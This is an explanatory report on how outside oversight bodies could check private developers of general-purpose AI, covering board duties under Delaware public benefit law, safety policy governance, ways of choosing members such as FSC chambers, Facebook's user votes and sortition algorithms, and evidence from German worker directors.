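# Representative Oversight Bodies for Private Developers of General-Purpose AI

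## Who decides at an AI developer, and what an outside body could change

A small number of private companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train general-purpose AI models, which can write, answer questions, program computers and carry out long tasks with little supervision. People inside these companies decide how the models behave, when others can use them and which safety rules apply, and those decisions affect everyone else. One way to include outsiders is an oversight body, a standing group drawn at least partly from outside the company, with a defined role in reviewing or making its decisions. Trusts, review boards, advisory councils and citizens' assemblies can all serve as oversight bodies. How much such a body can change depends on where it connects to the company's chain of authority.

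### From shareholders to executives

Shareholders elect a company's board of directors. The board appoints the chief executive, who runs the business day to day with other managers. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) explains that an AI company's board sets strategic priorities, oversees risk and can replace senior executives. But many directors work part-time and depend on management for information, so executives heavily influence what the board knows.

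Formal authority can also fail in practice. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026).

A company can also separate voting power from financial stake by issuing classes of shares with different rights. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, describes a single share that the founders hold through their own company. It carries no claim on profits but has 50.1% of the votes on general matters, so the founders can always outvote people who buy ordinary stock on those matters. An independent trust holds another class of shares, which generally elects a majority of the board.

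### What directors owe, and to whom

Directors have fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act carefully and loyally for the company and its shareholders. In Delaware, the American state whose company law matters most here, this has traditionally meant maximising the value of the shareholders' stake, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* (2013). The pressure to do this is greatest when somebody offers to buy the company. Under Delaware's *Revlon* rule, a board selling control must seek the highest price reasonably available.

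In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Twitter. He thinks its directors would have breached their duties by refusing Elon Musk's 2022 offer, even if they had thought Musk the wrong person to police a public forum, because the offer was so far above their advisers' valuation.

Directors of a public benefit corporation have a different duty. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires them to balance shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a specific public benefit named in the company's charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is, roughly, to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good. OpenAI moved its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation in October 2025.

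In July 2026, in *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*, Delaware Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook ruled for the first time on how this duty applies when control of a public benefit corporation changes hands. He held that he could not review the directors' decisions under *Revlon*, because the statute requires them to balance shareholders' interests with others. *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC* (2026), a note by the law firm Cooley, covers the reasoning. Had Twitter been a public benefit corporation, its board would have had much firmer grounds for turning Musk down.

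The form protects directors who want to give up money for the public benefit, but it does far less for anyone who wants to make them do so. The statute states that directors owe no duty to a person on account of that person's interest in the public benefit. A balancing decision passes if the directors were informed and disinterested and if some person of ordinary, sound judgment could have approved it, which is a low bar. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and together they must own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. Someone who owns no stock cannot bring that suit, even if a model has harmed them.

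The law requires similarly little reporting. The company must report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to shareholders and against standards its own board picks. Anthropic has gone further than this. In its *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which it plans to repeat every year, it publicly assesses itself against five goals and gives the trust the closing commentary. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic also acknowledges that its legal form does not make directors "directly accountable to other stakeholders".

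### Three decisions

The three kinds of decision that matter most to people outside a developer are changing the behaviour rules, releasing a model, and weakening a safety policy. All three fall within the board's legal authority to manage or direct the business, though in practice boards delegate much of that authority.

Decisions about releasing models are the best documented. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then the chief executive or a designee decides whether the model is safe enough to release. A safety committee of the non-profit that controls the company can halt the release. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. They approve a Risk Report, which sets out the dangers of the company's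 models and the case for going ahead, and decide on any release plans that follow from it. They tell the board and the trust afterwards.

As an exception, both the board and the trust must approve the report when the case for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to dangers that other developers' models pose anyway. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, calls these substantive safeguards but asks who ensures that executives obtain the approvals before proceeding, and how the company would settle a disagreement. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for management to defer to the board on a dangerous release.

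In a safety policy, or framework, a developer sets out how it will look for severe risks and what it will do about them. Most of these commitments began as voluntary ones, and the company can rewrite them, as Anthropic did in February 2026. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The new version dropped the promise to pause regardless of what competitors do. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful ones would determine the pace of development. It still promises to delay highly capable models in some circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind.

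Reasonable people can think this was the right decision. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI judged it better to be honest about constraints than to keep promises nobody would follow, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse. The procedure matters most for oversight. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them in consultation with the trust, which has no veto.

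It is harder to establish who approves the behaviour rules, the published documents that set out how a developer's models should act, such as Anthropic's constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec. The governance section of Anthropic's safety policy includes a process for approving changes to the policy itself but none for changes to the constitution. The two are connected because Anthropic plans to use AI to search its development logs for training that departs from the constitution, so whoever can amend the constitution can also change the standard for that check.

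### What twelve developers have put in writing

Anthropic and OpenAI are not typical. The widest comparison, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the organisation SaferAI, covers the frameworks that twelve developers published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. Researchers scored each framework from 0% (no mention) to 100% (exemplary) on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher first scored the governance criteria and another scored the rest, then two more checked the scores for consistency.

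Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median governance score was 20%, but a company that matched the best existing written commitment on every governance criterion would score 75%.

The figures on oversight are starker:

| What the researchers looked for | Highest scores | Everyone else |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oversight of AI risk by a committee of the board | OpenAI and Naver 90%, Anthropic 25% | Nine developers at 10% or below |
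| An oversight body outside the board | Anthropic 75%, Google DeepMind 10% | Ten developers at 0% |
| A promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings | None above 0% | All twelve at 0% |

Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether a model goes ahead. So most developers write down a procedure, but few name anyone outside management who can overrule the decision.

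These scores are limited because they rate only published documents, and a company may do more or less than it publishes. xAI, for example, released its Grok 4 model without the accompanying safety documentation, although its framework commits it to sharing evaluation results. A zero can also be misleading. Meta scores zero because its AI framework mentions no oversight body, but it has an Oversight Board that makes binding decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. Anthropic's 25% for board oversight is out of date because it is based on the company's May 2025 policy, and its 2026 filing describes a board committee on safety and risk.

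Stelling and colleagues also tracked how xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks. Some commitments got weaker without a clear justification. xAI's February 2025 version included outside testing of its safeguards, but by August the company said only that it "may" show unredacted publications to vetted testers. Without a record of the reasons for a change, an outsider cannot easily tell whether it was a sensible correction or a weakened commitment.

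### Acting for whom?

A body outside the board does not have to represent anyone. Representation means acting for others, and the word covers three relationships that are easy to confuse.

- **Authorised:** people give someone permission to act for them. A shareholder who signs a proxy form lets another person cast her vote.
- **Accountable:** people can call someone to answer afterwards, and can punish or remove them. A city councillor has to face the voters again.
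- **Resembling:** a group stands for a population because it is like that population. A jury does this roughly, although the local residents neither elected the jurors nor can dismiss them over a verdict.

A person can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others. For example, a councillor in her last term still has the authority voters gave her, but they have lost their main way of holding her accountable, which is the threat of voting her out.

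Expertise is different from representation. In July 2026 Anthropic's trust appointed Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve and Nobel laureate in economics. Anthropic (2026) said that trustees are chosen for their expertise and stressed that they hold no equity in the company. Bernanke may well judge the economic effects of AI better than any group of citizens could. But the public did not authorise him and cannot remove him, and his background is unlike most people's. Independence has the same limit, because freeing a member from the company does not make that member accountable to anyone else.

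The case for representation is strongest for the rules on how a model behaves. Whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon is largely a question for experts, but how it should answer people who disagree about religion or abortion is much less so.

### From being informed to choosing directors

Outside bodies also differ in what they can do once they have formed a view. Their powers make a rough scale, from weakest to strongest:

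1. **Being informed.** The body sees what the company has decided or plans to decide. Anthropic's trust normally receives Risk Reports at this level.
2. **Advising.** It can recommend a course before the decision, and the company can ignore it.
3. **Requiring a public answer.** The company may still refuse, but it has to give its reasons where others can read them. Anthropic's policy comes close without getting there: outside reviewers of a Risk Report can publish their criticisms, but the rules for these reviews include no duty on the company to reply.
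4. **Delaying.** The body can hold up a decision for a time, perhaps until someone has done more tests.
5. **Vetoing.** It can stop the decision, as OpenAI's safety committee can stop a release.
6. **Choosing directors.** It can decide who sits on the board and so, indirectly, who runs the company.

Schuett and colleagues consider several roles for an ethics board, such as advising directors, delaying or vetoing a release, and suggesting changes to a company's ethical principles. They expect such a board to reduce risk more when its decisions bind the company.

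The order is rough. Choosing directors comes first because the board can in principle make any decision, but this form of control is slow and imprecise. A body that elects directors may hear of a release only after executives have approved it. A veto is quicker but narrower, and it does little if executives control which cases reach the people who hold it.

For that reason, an oversight body should be judged by its independence and influence as well as its powers. It is independent if the company cannot control its members, money, agenda or conclusions. Its influence is how much it changes what the company would otherwise have decided. Influence is the hardest of the three to establish, because a developer that postpones a launch after a committee objects might have postponed it anyway.

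## How members are chosen: appointment, nomination by groups, election and lottery

Whoever chooses the members of an oversight body can influence its decisions without changing its formal powers. They can pick people who already agree with them, and members who want another term have a reason not to annoy them. The four main methods of choosing members are appointment, nomination by outside groups, election and lottery. These methods differ in whom the members answer to and in how someone could capture the body, meaning make it serve their own interests.

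### Appointment

In the simplest case, the company's managers or directors choose and invite the members, and later decide who gets another term. Facebook (2009) planned something similar when it announced a user council. The company would pick the "most insightful and constructive comments" on its draft site rules and invite the people who wrote them to be the founding members.

Appointment is quick and is the easiest way to get a particular kind of expert, but appointed members answer to whoever controls their reappointment. A single long term, with removal only for misconduct, makes members much less dependent on the company than a one-year term that the company can renew. It does not affect the initial choice, however, and a company that picks sympathetic people at the start may never need to pressure them.

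Sitting members can also choose their own successors, as Anthropic's trustees do. The company then has no part in later selections, but the members answer to hardly anyone except each other. Capture is slower and harder to see, because the founders choose the first members and those members choose people they know and respect. If the group drifts over the years, nobody outside it can vote the members out.

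### Nomination by outside groups

A company can instead let outside organisations fill the seats. For example, a trade union names one member and a consumer association names another. Each member answers to the organisation that named them, which can name someone else next time. The difficulty is deciding which organisations get a seat and how much each one's vote should count.

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), a non-profit that certifies responsibly managed forests, has been working since 1993 on how to share power among groups that often want opposite things. Its members include timber companies, environmental campaigners and Indigenous organisations. According to FSC's *Governance*, each of its more than 1,000 members joins a social, environmental or economic chamber, and each chamber has a third of the votes. Within each chamber, members from the global North hold half the votes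 and members from the South hold the other half. Within each of those halves, organisations hold 90% of the votes and individuals 10%.

The organisations in the southern half of the social chamber, for example, together hold 15% of the total vote, and the individuals there together hold about 1.7%. New members dilute only the votes of others in their own half-chamber. A timber company therefore cannot increase the economic chamber's one-third share of the vote by signing up 500 suppliers.

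FSC's *Rules of Procedure for the General Assembly 2025* (2025) set out how a motion passes. Members with more than half of the voting power in every chamber must take part. Let $s$, $e$ and $c$ be the shares voting yes in the social, environmental and economic chambers, leaving out abstentions. If the three chambers carry equal weight, the motion passes when

$$\min(s,e,c) > \tfrac{1}{2} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{s+e+c}{3} \ge \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

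A motion with 60% support in every chamber fails because it falls short of two thirds overall. Half of one chamber can also block any motion, though it holds only a sixth of the total vote.

At the 2022 FSC assembly, the economic chamber blocked two motions that had won a majority of the total vote, according to Earthsight's *Key changes blocked by industry at “make or break” FSC meeting*. One would have made tracking of certified wood mandatory, to stop companies passing off other wood as certified. It won 74% of the total vote and 90% of the environmental chamber, but failed because the economic chamber voted 54 to 46 against it. The other would have required companies that advertise an FSC certificate to handle at least some certified wood. It won 69% overall but also failed, with 74% of the economic chamber against it.

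Earthsight, a campaign group that wants much tougher rules, counts another motion, on FSC's internal culture, as an industry veto. That motion had only 52% support overall, so it would have missed the two-thirds mark anyway. The social and environmental chambers also use their veto. In the same year they blocked a proposal that 73% of the economic chamber backed, which Earthsight describes as a way to expel members for denigrating FSC.

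Whether the veto is a flaw depends on what would happen without it. Certification is voluntary, so timber companies that kept losing votes could leave for a weaker label. But the veto also causes delay. Utrecht University's *Motion by Utrecht biologist Joeri Zwerts on logging in primary forests* describes a dispute over logging in large intact forests that held the organisation back for ten years. Zwerts, an individual member of the environmental chamber, proposed the compromise that members adopted in 2025. At that year's assembly, members voted on 36 motions, and FSC (2025) lists 16 that passed. One calls for a "roadmap" towards a digital system for checking volumes of certified wood, a weaker measure than the related tracking motion that failed in 2022.

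The obvious way to capture a body like this is to get allies admitted to the other side's chamber. The 2014 text of FSC's *Statutes* guards against this in several ways. An applicant needs two existing members as sponsors, at least one from the chamber it wants to join. Companies must disclose their parent company and other commercial ties, and members can challenge an application. The board settles doubtful cases. It has twelve elected directors, four from each chamber, and a contested decision needs seven votes, including at least two from each chamber. Under the statutes, directors are expected to represent their part of the membership, not simply their own employer.

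This leaves open which chambers should exist. An Indigenous organisation can belong to any of FSC's three chambers, depending on whether its main aims are social, environmental or commercial. FSC's *Motions Outcomes* (2025) includes a proposal for a fourth, Indigenous chamber, but it is not among the motions that passed. If votes were still shared equally, a fourth chamber would cut each existing chamber's share from a third to a quarter and add another veto, and the existing chambers would have to vote for that. Groups that have seats at the start are therefore well placed to keep others out. People who belong to no organisation, including most people who use an AI model, also do badly under this system.

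### Election, and Facebook's user votes

Election gives members a direct link to a large public, since those who want to stay must answer to the voters. But a small organised group can capture an election when few people vote. The company can also capture it if it runs the election, because it then controls the voter list, the timing and how many people hear about the vote.

ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, held a worldwide election for some of its directors in 2000. Facebook ran the largest voting experiment inside a technology company. Its users voted on policies rather than people, but the experiment is still very informative about mass voting on a company's own platform.

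In February 2009 Facebook changed its terms of use in a way that seemed to give it permanent rights over whatever people posted. After an outcry it withdrew the change and promised users a vote on its governing documents. The result would bind the company if more than 30% of active registered users took part. Later changes would also go to a vote if 7,000 users commented on them. Decisions about products stayed with the company.

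Five Cambridge computer scientists, Bonneau, Preibusch and colleagues (2009), called Facebook's plan for user votes "democracy theatre" in *Comments on Facebook's Proposed Governance Scheme*. They pointed out that Facebook would write the options on the ballot, decide who counted as an active user and choose how prominently to advertise the vote, so it could influence both how many people voted and how many votes were required. Facebook had also translated the proposed terms into only a handful of the site's 53 languages.

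Facebook held three votes:

| Vote | Votes cast | Users, roughly | Votes needed to bind | Result | What Facebook did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2009 | Over 600,000 | 200 million | 60 million | Nearly three quarters for the new rules | Adopted them |
| June 2012 | 342,632 | 900 million | 270 million | 87% for keeping the old rules | Adopted the new ones |
| December 2012 | 668,872 | 1 billion | 300 million | 88% for keeping the old rules | Adopted the new ones |

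Turnout was about 0.3% in the first vote and below 0.1% in each of the other two. After the first vote, Facebook's general counsel said the company would consider lowering the turnout threshold (Ortutay, 2009, *Facebook to adopt new rules despite vote shortfall*, Associated Press), but it was still 30% three years later.

An organised campaign forced the second vote. Schaeffer, in a post for the Oxford Internet Institute, credits Europe versus Facebook, a group led by the Austrian law student Max Schrems, whose supporters pushed the number of comments past 7,000. eWeek's *Facebook to End User Voting on Privacy Policies* pointed out that by then it was easy to trigger a vote but nearly impossible to meet the turnout requirement. The comment threshold had stayed the same, while the number of votes needed to bind the company grew fivefold between the first vote and the last.

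The December 2012 vote was partly about whether Facebook should keep holding user votes. In *Proposed Updates to our Governing Documents*, Elliot Schrage (2012), a Facebook vice president, gave the company's case for ending them. He argued that the rule triggering a vote after 7,000 comments rewarded the quantity of comments over their quality, and that Facebook was now a listed company answerable to regulators around the world. Earlier that year, in *The Facebook Site Governance Vote*, he had named some of these checks, including a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission that required regular privacy audits.

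The complaint about comments is fair, but it justifies improving the trigger for votes rather than abolishing the votes. The argument about regulators is stronger, though regulators enforce the law and the votes covered choices that the law left open. Schrage also said that comments had changed the company's proposals where votes had not, and gave as an example clearer wording on how Facebook shares data with its affiliates. That is the company's own account, but it is plausible, since a drafter learns more from a specific objection than from a "no" vote.

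A lower threshold of 0.05% would have made the December vote binding on Facebook, but fewer than 600,000 people would have decided for a billion. Those voters were self-selected, and nobody knows whether the other users agreed with them. Lowering the threshold makes it harder for the company to ignore the result, but it gives the decision to whoever organises best. A random sample avoids this problem. If 1,000 randomly chosen users all answered, the result would usually fall within about three percentage points of what the whole billion thought.

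### Lottery

Choosing members by lot is called sortition. Its best-known use is the citizens' assembly, in which a randomly chosen group of people studies a question, deliberates and makes recommendations. Most assemblies are temporary, but since 2019 two Belgian regional parliaments have set up permanent bodies chosen by lot.

Organisers choose a panel by lottery in two stages, because most people picked at random would refuse to serve. They first invite thousands of randomly chosen people, and those who accept form a pool of volunteers. They then pick the panel from the pool, again at random but subject to quotas. For example, a panel of 40 might have to include between 19 and 21 women.

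The quotas correct for self-selection bias, since people who accept an invitation differ from those who decline. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) reports that typically only 2 to 5% accept, with university graduates among the groups more likely to do so. But quotas also make the lottery unequal, because volunteers from underrepresented groups need a higher chance of selection than those from overrepresented groups. The paper examines how equal the chances can be while still meeting every quota.

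#### The optimisation problem

Take a pool $N$ of $n$ volunteers and a panel of $k$ seats. For each feature $f$, such as education, and each value $v$ of it, such as "graduate", the organisers set a lower quota $\ell_{f,v}$ and an upper quota $u_{f,v}$. A panel $P$ is valid if it has $k$ members and

$$\ell_{f,v} \le |\{i \in P : f(i)=v\}| \le u_{f,v} \quad\text{for every } f \text{ and } v.$$

A lottery gives each valid panel $P$ a probability $\lambda_P$, and these probabilities add up to 1. The chance that volunteer $i$ gets a seat is the total probability of the panels that include $i$:

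$$\pi_i = \sum_{P \ni i} \lambda_P.$$

These chances always add up to $k$, so their average is $k/n$. The algorithm LEXIMIN looks for the lottery that solves

$$\max_{\lambda}\; \min_{i \in N}\; \pi_i.$$

It makes the smallest individual chance of being chosen as large as possible. If several lotteries tie, it picks the one with the largest second-smallest chance, then the largest third-smallest, and so on.

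There are far too many valid panels to list, so the program starts with a few and finds the fairest lottery over those. It then adds the panel that would improve fairness most, and repeats until no other panel would improve it. On ten real pools, this took between one second and 67 minutes on an ordinary laptop.

#### What it did on real panels

Flanigan and colleagues compared LEXIMIN with LEGACY, the algorithm previously used by the Sortition Foundation, a British organisation that recruits assemblies. LEGACY fills seats one at a time, picking at random among people whose selection seems unlikely to make the quotas hard to meet later. The ten pools came from six organisations in Europe and North America, for panels of 20 to 170 people.

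In nine of the ten volunteer pools, the LEGACY selection algorithm gave at least one person almost no chance of being chosen. The largest pool had 1,727 volunteers for 110 seats, so an equal lottery would have given everyone a 6.4% chance. The lowest chance in that pool was at most 0.03% under LEGACY and at least 2.6% under the LEXIMIN algorithm. Across the ten pools, the lowest chance under LEXIMIN was between 26% and 65% of what an equal lottery would have given, with a median of 49%. LEXIMIN helped more than a few outliers, since in the median pool 46% of volunteers had a smaller chance under LEGACY than anyone had under LEXIMIN.

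People who had almost no chance of being selected by LEGACY tended to have several over-represented traits, so they would probably have had just as little chance in any other pool for the same assembly.

#### A small example

Suppose that 40% of a country's adults are graduates and half are under 45. An organiser wants a panel of 30 that matches these proportions, with exactly 12 graduates and 15 people under 45. At typical response rates, 6,000 to 15,000 invitations bring in 300 volunteers, of whom 210 (70%) are graduates.

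With the education quota alone, the arithmetic is easy. Twelve seats for 210 graduates give each a 5.7% chance, and eighteen seats for the other 90 volunteers give each of them 20%. The age quota makes it harder, because only 70 volunteers are under 45 and just 10 of those are not graduates:

| Type of volunteer | In the pool | Seats under LEXIMIN | Chance under LEXIMIN | Chance under Goldilocks |
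| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Graduate, under 45 | 60 | 5 | 8.3% | 14% |
| Graduate, 45 or over | 150 | 7 | 4.7% | 2.6% |
| Non-graduate, under 45 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 69% |
| Non-graduate, 45 or over | 80 | 8 | 10% | 14% |

Older graduates are the most crowded group, so LEXIMIN gives them seven seats, the most it can. An eighth would leave only four seats for younger graduates, and the panel would then need eleven younger non-graduates when only ten volunteered. With seven, all ten younger non-graduates get a seat every time.

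That certainty is an invitation to cheat. If one of the 60 younger graduates claims not to have a degree, LEXIMIN will seat all eleven people who now appear to be younger non-graduates, and the liar's chance jumps from 8.3% to 100%. Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, trace this weakness to the way LEXIMIN raises low chances without regard to high ones. Their alternative, Goldilocks, penalises both extremes by minimising

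$$\frac{\max \pi}{\text{avg}\,\pi} + \gamma\,\frac{\text{avg}\,\pi}{\min \pi},$$

where $\gamma$ sets how much the low end matters. The last column of the table uses $\gamma = 1$. Lying pays less there, but older graduates lose nearly half of their already small chance. The example is harsher than most real pools. On data from actual assemblies, Goldilocks came close to the best possible result at both ends at once.

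LEXIMIN has another drawback. It spreads its lottery over few panels, so some volunteers may almost always, or almost never, be chosen together. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) presents a method that gives every panel meeting the quotas an equal chance. The result is the same as drawing names at random and starting again whenever the panel breaks a quota, but the method is much faster. It worked on 78 of 86 real selection problems. When one set of quotas was left out, such as those for age, the new method was more likely than older ones to meet them by chance. This is useful because organisers cannot set a quota for everything. Individual chances of selection are less equal than under LEXIMIN, though a variant of the method can correct for that.

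A selection algorithm can choose panel members only from the people who volunteered. If an assembly on AI attracts mainly enthusiasts and people who are frightened of AI, perfectly balancing the panel by age, sex and education will not bring in the indifferent majority. Organisers could ask volunteers how they feel about AI and set a quota to match survey data, but opinions are easier to misreport than any other trait because nobody can check them.

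#### Whom a lottery member answers to

A member chosen by lot, like a juror, is accountable to no one and represents the public only by resembling it. This lack of accountability also protects members from outside pressure, because they have no sponsor to please or campaign to fund.

Anyone who wants to capture a body chosen by lottery will do better to target the organiser, who sets the quotas, sends the invitations and runs the draw. The draw is the easiest of these steps to protect. For an assembly in Michigan, the organisers converted the output of the LEXIMIN selection algorithm into a list of 1,000 panels numbered 000 to 999, showed volunteers how many of the panels they were on, and picked one by drawing three digits live from lottery machines. Once the members meet, somebody has to choose the question and the experts, and those choices are much harder to protect.

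### Whose public?

Every method except appointment requires deciding which public the body should represent. National and city assemblies can skip this question because they draw on their own residents, but an AI model may have users in nearly every country, and it also affects people who have never used it.

Users are the easiest members of the public to find, because the company has a list of them, and they know the product. Facebook opened its 2009 vote to everyone who was an active user on a particular day. But a list of users leaves out a job applicant whose CV an employer runs through a model, or a pensioner who gets a convincing call in a cloned voice. It also gives more weight to the places where the company has sold most.

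A company may find it harder to ignore a panel drawn from citizens of its home country, because that country's courts and legislature can compel it to act. But those citizens also need the extra voice least, since they already elect the legislature.

The broadest group an oversight body could represent is everyone affected by the developer's decisions. Delaware law already requires directors of public benefit corporations to balance the interests of people materially affected by the corporation's conduct against other interests. This group is hard to use as a basis for choosing members because who is affected depends on the decision. A change in how a model talks to its users mostly affects those users, while a release that raises the risk of a catastrophe affects everyone.

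The choice changes the panel a great deal. Take four invented countries and 40 seats:

| Country | People | Users | Seats by population | Seats by country | Seats by users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The developer's home, rich | 300 million | 180 million | 6 | 10 | 18 |
| Very large, middle-income | 1,400 million | 160 million | 28 | 10 | 16 |
| Mid-sized, poor | 250 million | 20 million | 5 | 10 | 2 |
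| Small, rich | 50 million | 40 million | 1 | 10 | 4 |

The home country gets 15% of the seats if they are allocated by population, 25% if each country gets the same number, and 45% if they are allocated by number of users. Allocating by population gives the very large country a majority. Giving each country the same number of seats prevents that, but gives a resident of the small country 28 times as much representation as a resident of the large one. Allocating by users may seem neutral, but it leaves the poor country with almost no representation, even though the model may affect people there through foreign employers and imported software long before most of them use it themselves.

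FSC's split between North and South is a compromise of the same kind. It fixes each side's share in advance, however many members each has, which stops the richer side from winning by having more members. The split is also crude, because it treats everyone in the South as a single bloc, and FSC's board has to decide which countries belong on each side.

For rules about the model's behaviour, it might be sensible to start by drawing members from users, with some seats reserved for people who are affected without using the model. For decisions about catastrophic risk, there is a stronger case for drawing from the whole population, but sampling the world's population is hard. Sampling even one country can be difficult. In Germany, municipalities hold the population registers, so organisers have to choose which towns to draw from before they can send letters, and *City Sampling for Citizens'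 Assemblies* (2025) develops algorithms for doing this proportionally. There is no register for the whole world. If a developer wanted to run a global lottery now, its own customer list would be by far the easiest place to start, but the developer would then control the first stage of the draw.

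## Worker and public directors on company boards

Outsiders can also join the board, where they see its papers, question executives and vote. Most of the evidence on how this works comes from Germany, where employees elect part of the board at many companies. Employees are hardly outsiders, but worker directors are in much the same position as a public representative would be, because shareholders usually choose most of the board. A smaller and more unusual case is COMSAT, an American satellite company where the President appointed three of the directors.

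### Codetermination in Germany

In German stock corporations, an executive board runs the business, and a supervisory board appoints the executives, sets their pay, and can dismiss them. The supervisory board also takes part in important decisions such as large investments. Codetermination is the legal right of employees to elect some of the supervisory board's members.

Three laws set the main rules:

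| Law | Companies covered | Seats for workers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1951 | Mining, coal and steel companies with more than 1,000 employees | Half |
| 1952 | Companies with more than 500 employees and, until 1994, nearly all new stock corporations of any size | One third |
| 1976 | Companies in other industries with more than 2,000 employees | Half, but the chair breaks ties |

In the arrangement in the last row, the chair is generally a shareholder representative. If a board of 20 splits ten to ten, the chair casts a second vote and the shareholders win, which is why people call this arrangement near-parity.

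Employees choose their directors by secret ballot. Most or all of these directors must work for the company, though at larger firms unions can nominate some candidates from outside. Many also sit on a works council, a separate body that has a say over matters such as working hours and dismissals. Employee-elected directors have the same rights on the supervisory board as the directors shareholders elect.

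### The 1994 reform as an experiment

Some economists expected codetermination to do serious damage. In 1979 Michael Jensen and William Meckling predicted that workers with a say in running the firm would start "eating it up" by turning its assets into pay and benefits, and that investors would foresee this and put their money elsewhere. A simple comparison of companies with and without worker directors cannot show whether they were right, because the law assigns worker directors mostly to big companies, which differ from small ones in many other ways.

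A political compromise produced a much better comparison. In 1994 the German government wanted to abolish the one-third rule for all stock corporations with up to 500 employees, but the opposition, which controlled the upper house, wanted to keep it. They agreed to abolish it only for corporations founded on or after 10 August 1994. Older ones had to keep their worker directors permanently and could not escape the rule by re-founding themselves as new stock corporations. Two similar companies founded a few weeks apart could therefore differ for decades in whether they had to have worker directors.

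In *Labor in the Boardroom*, Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2020) compared stock corporations founded in the two years before the cutoff with those founded in the two years after. As a further check, they subtracted the corresponding difference between older and younger limited liability companies, which the reform did not affect, to remove differences due only to a company's age. The reform did change boards. At small listed corporations, workers held 29.9% of supervisory seats in the older group and 3.0% in the younger one.

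| Outcome | Estimated effect of giving workers one third of the seats |
| --- | --- |
| Pay, allowing for who works at the company | 0.4% to 2.3% higher, which could be chance; the simpler comparison rules out more than 4% |
| Workers' share of the value the company produces | About 3 percentage points lower, which could be chance |
| Fixed assets per worker, such as buildings and equipment | Roughly 55% to 80% higher, with a margin of error about as large as the estimate |
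| Profits | No detectable difference |

For comparison, studies of American unions typically find that members earn 10% to 20% more than non-members. The investment figures are too imprecise to take literally, but their direction is the opposite of what Jensen and Meckling predicted. The data on profits do not include dividends. Founders do not seem to have feared worker directors much, since they did not rush to incorporate just after the cutoff.

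These results come mostly from small companies. Fewer than 7% of the stock corporations founded after the reform had reached 500 employees. The study also compares one third of the seats with none, so it does not show what near-parity does at a company the size of Siemens. An older study by Jan Svejnar, which Jäger and colleagues cite, found that the 1951 law raised wages in coal and steel by about 6%. That would fit the idea that half the seats have a much larger effect than a third, but Svejnar had only industry averages. None of this research measured whether worker directors made products safer or improved how companies treated the public, which would matter more at an AI developer than wages.

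### Evidence from other countries

Jäger and Schoefer's (2026) research review, *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, reports slightly more positive results from Finland, where a 1991 law gave employees a right to representation at companies with at least 150 workers. Wages rose slightly compared with those at smaller companies, and output per worker rose more. Finnish companies negotiate the form of representation with their employees, and it tends to involve sharing information more than votes. Large French companies began adding worker directors in 2015, and a recent study found results similar to those in Germany and Finland, even though French employers and unions are much more hostile to each other.

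Jäger, Schoefer and the economist Shakked Noy also studied how ten major reforms across 14 European democracies affected whole economies. They found no significant effect on wage growth, productivity growth or national income per person, although the margins of error were wide.

Jäger and Schoefer offer three explanations for why worker directors have such small effects. Worker directors are almost always in the minority, so the other directors can outvote them. Many European employees already have an informal say at work. And unions and employment law may already address the problems that board seats would otherwise address. The first explanation would apply just as much to public directors at an AI developer. The other two might not, because the public has no works council there and little informal contact with managers, so a public seat could add more than a worker seat does in Germany.

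### COMSAT's presidential directors

Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT) in 1962 to run the American part of a worldwide satellite system. *Organization and Control of Communications Satellites* (Levin, 1965) describes the founding Act as a compromise between giving the whole system to the existing telephone and telegraph companies (carriers) and having the government own it. COMSAT was to be an ordinary profit-making company except for its board. According to a White House (1975) press release, the President appointed three of its 15 directors for three-year terms. The carriers that owned stock elected six directors each year, and the other shareholders elected the remaining six.

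Lee Loevinger, then a Justice Department official, told the COMSAT History Project, a series of interviews with people involved in the company, that he had suggested the presidential seats. The bill had stalled in the Senate, and he thought the idea probably did as much as anything to get it moving. So the seats were at least partly a way to pass the bill, which may help explain why it is hard to say what the people in them were supposed to do.

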